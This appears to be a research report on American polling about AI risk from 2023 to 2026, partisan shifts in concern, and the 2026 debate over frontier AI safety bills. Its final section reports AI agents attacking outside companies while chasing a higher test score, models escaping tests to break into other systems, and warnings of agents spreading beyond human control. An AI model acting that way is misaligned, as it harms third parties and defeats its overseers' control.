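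Between 2023 and 2025 the share who were more concerned went from 52% to 50%. Whether that counts as a fall depends on the margin of error, which measures how far a result may stray by chance because Pew interviews a few thousand people and not everyone. For its 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew gives a margin of 1.8 percentage points. In about 95 of 100 such surveys, the result would lie within 1.8 points of the true figure for all adults. A comparison of two surveys has a larger margin, because both results can be off. With 1.8 points for each survey, the margin for the difference is

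√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points.

A 2-point fall is smaller than the margin of error for a difference between two surveys, so chance alone could have produced it. Pew's 2025 sample was larger, at 5,023 people, which makes its margin somewhat smaller. But each survey's margin would have to be about 1.4 points or less to distinguish a 2-point fall from chance, and Pew's rounding to whole numbers adds to the doubt. The earlier rise from 38% to 52% is more than five times the margin for a difference.

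The share of American adults who had heard or read a lot about AI also rose, from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 47% in 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Most of that increase came after concern had levelled off, so greater familiarity with AI seems neither to have calmed the public nor to have alarmed it further.

Overall concern held steady because a rise among younger Americans offset a decline among those in late middle age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Results for a single age group are less precise, but the figure for the older group fell in every survey after 2023.

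### Fear of human extinction

Pew's question does not mention catastrophe, but the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, 43% of 1,989 adults were. The share who were not concerned had grown from 40% to 47%.

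Concern then fell further. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed from 27 November to 3 December 2024 were concerned about this outcome. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in a survey of 1,112 adult citizens at the end of June, which had a margin of error of about 4 points.

Concern on this question probably fell and then recovered. The drop from 46% to 37% is roughly twice what sampling error could explain, and two separate surveys found the low level. Some of the drop may come from a change of method, since YouGov asked adults the question on a single day in 2023, whereas the June 2025 result comes from a longer survey of citizens about AI. But a change of method in 2023 or 2024 would not explain why the figure rose again between March and June 2025.

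In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals and had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Since even conservatives were at 44%, the share of all Americans who were concerned was probably higher than the 43% of June 2025, and may well have passed the 46% of April 2023.

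### Other repeated questions

The best evidence that public concern fell after 2023 comes from Bentley University and Gallup surveys that ask whether AI does more harm than good. Semafor reported that attitudes improved for two years, until the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. The earlier improvement does not necessarily contradict Pew's findings, because a person can feel uneasy about where AI is heading and still judge that it has done little harm so far.

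Other pollsters found that opinion of AI grew more negative from early 2025. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Fear of extinction was still low during the first part of this rise, so people were becoming more pessimistic about AI for other reasons.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar change over the following year. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Research!America (2026), which asked in 2020, 2024 and 2026 about AI's benefits and risks to quality of life, also found that more people saw AI as a risk over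 time.

None of these questions measures concern about catastrophic risk separately. Much of the recent pessimism is about jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, with the largest increase among adults under 30.

### The polls of 2026

By 2026 pollsters were asking about AI much more often, and in more detail. Their methods differed a good deal.

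| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Method | Adults | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, first wave | 17 February–20 March | Online panel with random recruitment | 1,330 | About 3.5 points |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | Live telephone interviews, random dialling | 1,397 | 3.3 points |
| Annenberg, second wave | 16 June–19 July | Online panel with random recruitment | 1,320 | Probably similar to the first |
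| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | Online | 1,277 | 3 points |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Panel with random recruitment, online and by telephone | 2,140 | 2.9 points |

Pollsters give some answers extra weight so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other respects, which widens the margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts this "design effect" at 1.68 for its first wave. Dividing the sample size of 1,330 by 1.68 gives about 790, so that wave is about as precise as a purely random sample of 790 people.

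Most Americans in these polls wanted AI companies to be more careful. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. AP-NORC is a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

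The "new high" in the Reuters headline is less certain. It refers to the 39% who said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference a little over 4, so opinion may not have changed that month.

Three polls that September measured concern about AI as a threat to people more directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In another poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten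 human survival.

Quinnipiac also asked which of the two routes to catastrophe worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The Trump administration's priorities are similar, since its testing plans cover weapons and cyberattacks more fully than loss of control. But most Americans wanted a slower pace than the administration did. Given four options for what American companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

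People can be hostile to AI for reasons that have little to do with the risks of frontier AI. In the first wave of surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and 41% of workers worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI. Opposition to data centres had risen sharply by the summer (Rozansky, 2026). When Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in March, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water use.

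### Safety or a national lead?

Opponents of regulation in Washington argued that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, 73% said it was more important to ensure that AI was developed safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to keep a lead over other countries. The gap was wider on a shorter question in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. In that poll, 76% said safety was their priority and 12% said innovation.

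The wording of both questions favours safety. Hardly anyone opposes developing a technology "responsibly", while the alternative leaves out what would happen if another country took the lead. An official who thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous could reasonably call this a false choice. A fairer question would describe that danger too.

Quinnipiac at least included a downside in its question, and found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. But a slowdown is not much of a sacrifice for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. People might answer differently if the downside were a later cure for a disease or a weaker army.

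The AP-NORC poll avoids this problem because respondents rated each goal separately and could have called them all very important. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So people favor safety even without a forced choice, though forcing the choice probably exaggerates how little they care about the race.

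All these results come from one month in 2026, so they cannot show how Americans would have answered in early 2025, when the Trump administration made AI dominance its official policy.

### How much the wording matters

Two polls of Americans, conducted within eleven days of each other in April 2023, gave very different results. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then polled 2,444 adults to replicate and extend YouGov's work. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty years.

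YouGov's question is ambiguous, which explains part of the gap. People who think extinction is very unlikely may still say they are concerned about it because it would be so terrible. Others may take "concerned" to mean expecting extinction or spending time worrying about it. Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately, and got lower figures for both.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, which survey researchers call agreement bias. In another 2023 poll, YouGov asked how likely various events were to wipe out humanity. 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans seriously expect aliens to kill everyone, so some of the 44% for AI probably reflects agreement bias too. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the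 human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. That is close to its usual result for AI, which suggests that the AI question also measures a more general unease.

A question's introduction can also influence people's answers. YouGov's April 2023 poll found 69% support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, but it first told respondents that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one, and quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents who had never thought about a pause therefore heard an argument for it from prominent supporters, and none against it, before they answered.

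The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the question does. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Annenberg's first wave, which overlapped with that poll, offered a neutral answer. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Telephone interviews may explain part of the difference, but the neutral option is the more likely cause. A middle option also draws people away from either side in Pew's question, where more than a third say they are equally concerned and excited.

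YouGov's online panel poses a different problem, because it consists of people who have signed up to take surveys. Weighting can make respondents resemble the population in age or education, but not so easily in their interest in technology. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A panel with too many AI users would exaggerate fear of extinction. It might also understate general pessimism, because in June 2025 people who used AI every week were much more likely than others to expect good effects on society. This bias would distort a trend less than a single figure, provided the panel's makeup stays much the same.

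The September 2026 polls also followed weeks of alarming news about runaway AI agents and warnings from the companies' own researchers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. The answers may therefore reflect a temporary reaction more than settled opinion. But in Quinnipiac's polls, which offer the best check available, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. Fear of extinction may have risen more in response to the news, but Quinnipiac would need to repeat its question about human survival in a month with less alarming news to show this.

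Despite these problems, more Americans still viewed AI negatively than positively in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five high-quality surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found this in all five, though the size of the majority changed with the wording and answer options. But people can be negative for very different reasons. When Pew asked people in 2025 why they rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common answer was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, October 2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which AI ranked above climate change as a source of fear, but the fears were about politics and the economy.

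### Britain

There is much less evidence from Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in concern in September 2026, after a week of public warnings. The finding matches the American trend but comes too late to show whether Britons had become less worried by early 2025, when ministers delayed their AI bill and renamed the AI Safety Institute. Its timing also makes it hard to tell a lasting change from a reaction to the news.

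### Did leaders follow a change in opinion?

Pew's figures rule out a large and lasting fall in Americans' general concern about AI during the political retreat on AI safety. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error, the share who were more concerned than excited could have fallen by only about 5 points between August 2023 and June 2025. That share was 52% in the survey before Schumer's group left licensing out of its May 2024 roadmap, and 51% in the survey after.

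Public concern may still have dipped briefly, because Pew did no survey on this question between August 2024 and June 2025. Much of the political retreat happened in those ten months, when Trump won the election and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. The low figures for fear of extinction, 36% and 37%, come from the same period. An adviser who looked only at those polls could have concluded that the public was losing interest in the danger Sunak had described.

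But that dip cannot explain the decisions that came before it. YouGov's last reading of 2023 was still 43%, and the next comparable figure is from the end of 2024, so it is unclear exactly when the fall began. By then Congress had given up on licensing, France had renamed the next summit and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The recovery did not change policy in Washington either. Fear of extinction was back at 43% by the end of June 2025, and three weeks later the White House published a plan to win the AI race.

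## Did political leaders change their priorities while voters did not?

Both leaders and voters changed, although Americans overall were about as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023. Leaders made different decisions, but no study has counted how often they discussed catastrophic risk before and after 2023. Concern about AI fell among Republican voters and rose among Democratic voters, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out in the national figures. However, very few voters treated AI as one of their most important issues, so a politician who dropped the subject risked little.

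### What researchers have counted

The largest count of political speech shows that politicians are talking about AI more. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including the American and British ones, for words connected with AI and automation. The share containing them rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

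A language model then picked out the speeches about AI and work and classified what each speaker wanted to do. It agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases. Of the policy responses it found, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. Most of the rest were about training. Governing parties were more inclined to treat AI as an opportunity than opposition parties with similar ideologies were.

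This is consistent with governments seeing AI mainly as a source of growth, but it does not show that they had turned away from safety. Chueri and Törnberg give the mix of responses only for the period as a whole, so it may have been much the same in 2023. They also classified only the speeches about work, which made up about a third of AI speeches even in 2026. Anything politicians said about biological weapons or loss of control is mostly in the other two-thirds. The study also covers only debates in lower houses, so it leaves out the Senate hearings at which Altman testified.

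The closest thing to a count of views on AI in Congress is NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, from June 2026. In it, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view from their party's majority. Mathur calls the method subjective, and nobody did the same exercise in 2023 to allow a comparison.

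Some evidence suggests that the parties were closer then. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less keen on regulation than Democratic ones, but the gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans supported government regulation of AI. The surveys covered local officials, not members of Congress, but Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, told Mathur that much of the early cooperation between the parties had "ground to a halt".

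Companies' language changed less than their lobbying positions might suggest. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted selected words in the articles on OpenAI's website.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

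OpenAI used the word "safety" far more often in 2024, when Schumer's group left licensing out of its roadmap, than in 2023. If the pace of the first seven months of 2025 had held, that year would have ended with about 550 mentions, fewer than in 2024 but well above 2023. These totals aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, and "safety" can refer to protecting children as well as to preventing a catastrophe. Mentions of "governance" fell steadily after 2023, which fits Altman's loss of interest in a licensing agency, though the numbers are small.

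*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scored 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, two by each, for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. The paper warns that the scores are rough guides and that people write differently for different occasions. The dates are a bigger problem for studying the retreat after 2023, because only Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote one text in 2023 and the other later, and their scores moved in opposite directions.

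Other studies interpret what people said without measuring how often they said it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorts the testimony at six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 into themes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security by the time they advised Trump's officials on the AI Action Plan. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a "vibe shift" between the Senate hearings of May 2023 and May 2025. It was written by a witness at three congressional hearings who favours light regulation. These interpretations can explain a change in argument, but choosing different hearings might make the change look larger or smaller.

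Leaders can also change what they say without changing what they most want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who recalled that Biden's senior officials, in private, talked above all about keeping China from winning. If that is right, Trump's officials were partly saying the same thing in public. Decisions such as Trump's revocation of the reporting duty and the British government's failure to introduce its promised bill are stronger evidence that priorities changed.

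A gap between leaders and the public can also exist without anyone having changed their mind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that elite respondents were less likely than others to put safety ahead of innovation. It compared socioeconomic groups, not politicians with voters. It also cannot show when the difference arose, so elites may always have cared less about AI safety than the public did.

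### Wide concern, low priority

A voter can fear AI and still choose a candidate because of rent or immigration. Political scientists call an issue's weight relative to other issues its salience, and AI's salience was very low.

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

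That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. So roughly 7% of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity (2 out of 27) named it as a top issue, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These numbers are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people gave AI priority.

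Saying that voters don't care is probably too harsh. Some respondents may have agreed with an alarming statement without firmly believing it, as in the earlier polls about aliens. Others may have thought the danger was distant, or seen no difference between the parties on it. A voter who believes that neither candidate will do anything about AI has little reason to base their vote on it.

The AP-NORC Center sets a harder test each December by asking people to list, in their own words, up to five problems that the government should work on in the coming year. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) gives the answers of 1,146 adults from December 2025. AI was not among the ten most common answers, which ranged from immigration, at 44%, to taxes, at 13%. The pollsters discuss some topics that only 3% or 4% of people named, but they don't mention AI, so it was probably rare. They also give no figure for AI in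 2023 or 2024, so the poll cannot show whether AI mattered more to voters when Sunak and Biden were promoting safety.

News coverage gave readers few reminders of existential risk. In a sample of articles about AI's harms, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of North American coverage and societal risks in 50.9%. The sample is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether journalists lost interest after 2023.

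A made-up example shows how little a politician could lose. Suppose that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues and that half of them support a particular senator. Suppose also that a third of those supporters care mainly about catastrophic risk, and the rest about jobs, data centres or children. If the senator abandons frontier safety and a quarter of the supporters who care mainly about catastrophic risk switch sides, the loss is a quarter of one percentage point:

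6% × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.25%

That would matter only in a very close race. The senator might also gain support from companies that care intensely about regulation. Low salience also meant that Sunak could take up frontier safety in 2023 without much demand from voters, and that later ministers could turn to growth without much protest.

An issue can quickly become a priority for voters, though. AP-NORC found that only 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion nationally. By December 2024 the figure was 16%, and a year later it had fallen to 4%. Lakshya Jain, who runs polling at The Argument, thinks AI might follow a similar course. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Argument ran its own poll a few weeks before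 AI agents attacked real targets in July 2026, so its 6% figure may soon have been out of date.

### Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions

Voters' views on AI also changed, but differently in each party, which weakens the claim that only leaders moved. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Democrats rose by five. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows the parties moving in opposite directions on two other questions. All these figures include independents with the party they lean towards.

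| Pew question | Years | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% | 52% to 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | 62% to 67% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | 59% to 59% |

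A national figure is an average of its groups, weighted by their size. If each party made up half of all adults, the share who were more concerned than excited would have been

- 2023: (59 + 46) ÷ 2 = 52.5%
- 2025: (50 + 51) ÷ 2 = 50.5%

which is close to what Pew found. The Republican fall took 4.5 points off the total and the Democratic rise put 2.5 back. Anyone who looked only at the total would have seen almost no change, while a 13-point difference between the parties disappeared. The question about companies hides the movement completely, because the total was 59% both times. Results for one party have a wider margin of error than results for all adults, so the Democrats' five-point rise is less certain than the Republicans' nine-point fall.

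In the YouGov polls described earlier, concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but stayed near 45% among conservatives. This does not conflict with Pew's result, because the two pollsters asked about different things, grouped respondents differently and finished polling more than a year apart.

Other polls from 2026 also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Together, the polls suggest that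 Republicans were more worried in 2023, that the two parties were level by mid-2025 and that Democrats were more worried by 2026. Confirming this shift would require polls that asked the same question throughout the period.

Republican leaders could turn against AI regulation more easily because their supporters were becoming less uneasy about AI at the same time. Half of those supporters, however, were still more concerned than excited about it.

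### Did supporters follow their leaders?

One explanation is that voters took their views from politicians. An elite cue is a signal from party leaders or other prominent figures that leads their supporters to adopt a view. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, traces the idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people rely on political elites instead of working through complicated issues themselves. Cues tend to work best when the issue is complex and people know little about it, as is the case with frontier AI.

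If voters were following their party's leaders, Republicans should have grown less concerned after Trump and Vance began to praise AI and dismiss caution, and Democrats should have changed their views when their own leaders did. Voters might instead have reacted to who was president, whatever anyone said about AI. In that case, the president's supporters would become less concerned and his opponents more suspicious. The change would be greatest on survey questions about the government, and it would reverse when the other party won the White House.

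Answers to the question about confidence in the government look a lot like reactions to the president. Democrats were 16 points less sceptical than Republicans in 2024, under Biden, and 13 points more sceptical in February 2026, under Trump. Polling on subjects other than AI shows the same pattern. In AP-NORC polls, the share of Republicans who were very or extremely confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's main problems rose from 1% in December 2023 to 35% a year later, when Trump had won but not yet taken office. But party loyalty may not fully explain the change, because Democrats who wanted AI regulation had good reason to lose confidence in a government that was repealing it.

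Either explanation would predict the nine-point fall in Republican concern, but neither would predict conservatives' steady fear of extinction unless alarming news in 2026 cancelled out their leaders' influence. Among Democrats, concern about AI in daily life had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. That part of the increase cannot have been a reaction to Trump and was probably a response to the arrival of ChatGPT.

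Democratic politicians may also have been following their voters rather than persuading them to oppose AI. When Mathur asked members of Congress to check how she had classified them, so many Democratic offices objected to the label "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, told her that if many people in a district were losing their jobs, they would demand to know what their representative was doing about it.

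The polls are not enough to determine which of these causes mattered most. Pew's 2023 and 2025 figures come from before and after an entire election campaign, so nobody can tell from them whether Republican concern fell before or after Trump returned to office. Some of the change may also reflect who identifies as Republican, since the party's average falls when a worried Republican leaves, even if that person's opinion of AI stays the same. Researchers could rule that out by interviewing the same people repeatedly. They could also tell a random half of a group of Republicans what Trump thinks about AI safety and compare their answers with those of the other half. That experiment could show that a cue can change opinion, but not that it caused the fall after 2023.

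## How far did frontier AI safety return to US politics in 2026?

Frontier AI safety returned to American political debate in 2026. By September, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for slower development, senators of both parties were negotiating a safety bill, and President Trump was calling fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. But Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December. The main federal response was an accord in which six companies promised to check their own systems and hire outside auditors.

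### From hacking tools to runaway agents

In the first half of 2026, officials worried mainly that people would use AI to hack. Anthropic's Mythos models had made this danger more pressing, and Trump's order of 2 June set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that biological risks might soon follow, and that risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He was glad that more policymakers were willing to act, but feared that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

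Within weeks there was evidence of AI acting on its own. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. They also compromised a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In 2023, the idea that a system might pursue its goal in ways its makers never intended was mostly theoretical. Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. He later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

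Other companies had similar failures, so it was hard to blame the problem on one careless laboratory. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

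On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the text. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

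The signatories wanted governments to have a way of slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. This was less than the immediate six-month halt that the 2023 pause letter had called for, but far more employees of the companies that would have to slow down signed this time.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met with the main developers on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. It described its testing framework to them but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

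### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. He warned that the race to build self-improving models, which could help create their own successors, might end in human extinction. People close to the Senate talks said his resignation was the main motive for a new bipartisan bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His resignation thus affected Congress more quickly than the 2023 extinction statement had, though the July attacks had already alarmed many members.

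OpenAI began lobbying for federal rules in the same week. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. He also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Sixteen months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that he did not think the country needed NIST to set standards. In a personal essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the danger of AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

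Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for a global slowdown in AI development in a 3,800-word essay, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman also called for a slowdown, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) counts leaders of Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those who wanted a slower race.

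The companies' conduct did not always match these appeals. On 29 September OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. That day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, and its draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list every serious risk they can think of to avoid lawsuits. But asking governments to slow the whole industry seems unlikely to help Anthropic sell shares.

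### What Trump, Sacks and Johnson said

Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On social media he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

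Trump's claim about existing powers was partly right. In June his administration had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. But officials had improvised that action, and the export laws they relied on set no safety standard that developers could check their models against.

Trump softened his tone after September. In November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. But two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

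David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down themselves if they thought the frontier was moving too fast, without using the federal government to force their competitors to do the same. Some of Trump's other allies, including venture capitalists, thought the leading companies were exaggerating the danger to get rules that would protect their position.

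The House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed with Sacks, telling reporters, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He opposed a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", an argument that Treasury officials also made. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. Sunak had given nearly the same reason in 2023 for not regulating.

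Sacks's argument is sound if a company fears only its own models. A developer that distrusts its newest system can stop training it, as OpenAI briefly did. But the companies also fear what their rivals will build, which is why Anthropic had in February given up its promise to pause. They might try to agree on a slower pace, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since large firms can often afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. But it does not explain why more than a thousand employees, most of whom do not set company strategy, signed the July statement.

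### The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz bill

The most promising bill in Congress came from Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) and Ted Cruz. It built on the standards and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. It was surprising that Cruz was helping to write a bill that would require tests, since in May 2025 he had compared testing regimes to something out of Orwell.

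The senators did not publish a text, so the details come from aides and lobbyists. Basu describes a fairly narrow plan under which companies would test for catastrophic risks and report them. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so. Stan reported that the September draft also included a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. The accounts probably differ because the senators had not settled how strict the bill should be.

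The bill's prospects faded within three weeks. On 10 September the senators thought they might introduce it the following week, and people involved considered it the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the November elections. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. By 15 September Thune was saying he would see whether it got "any traction". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said on 29 September there would be no committee action before the elections. Cruz said he was frustrated that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement".

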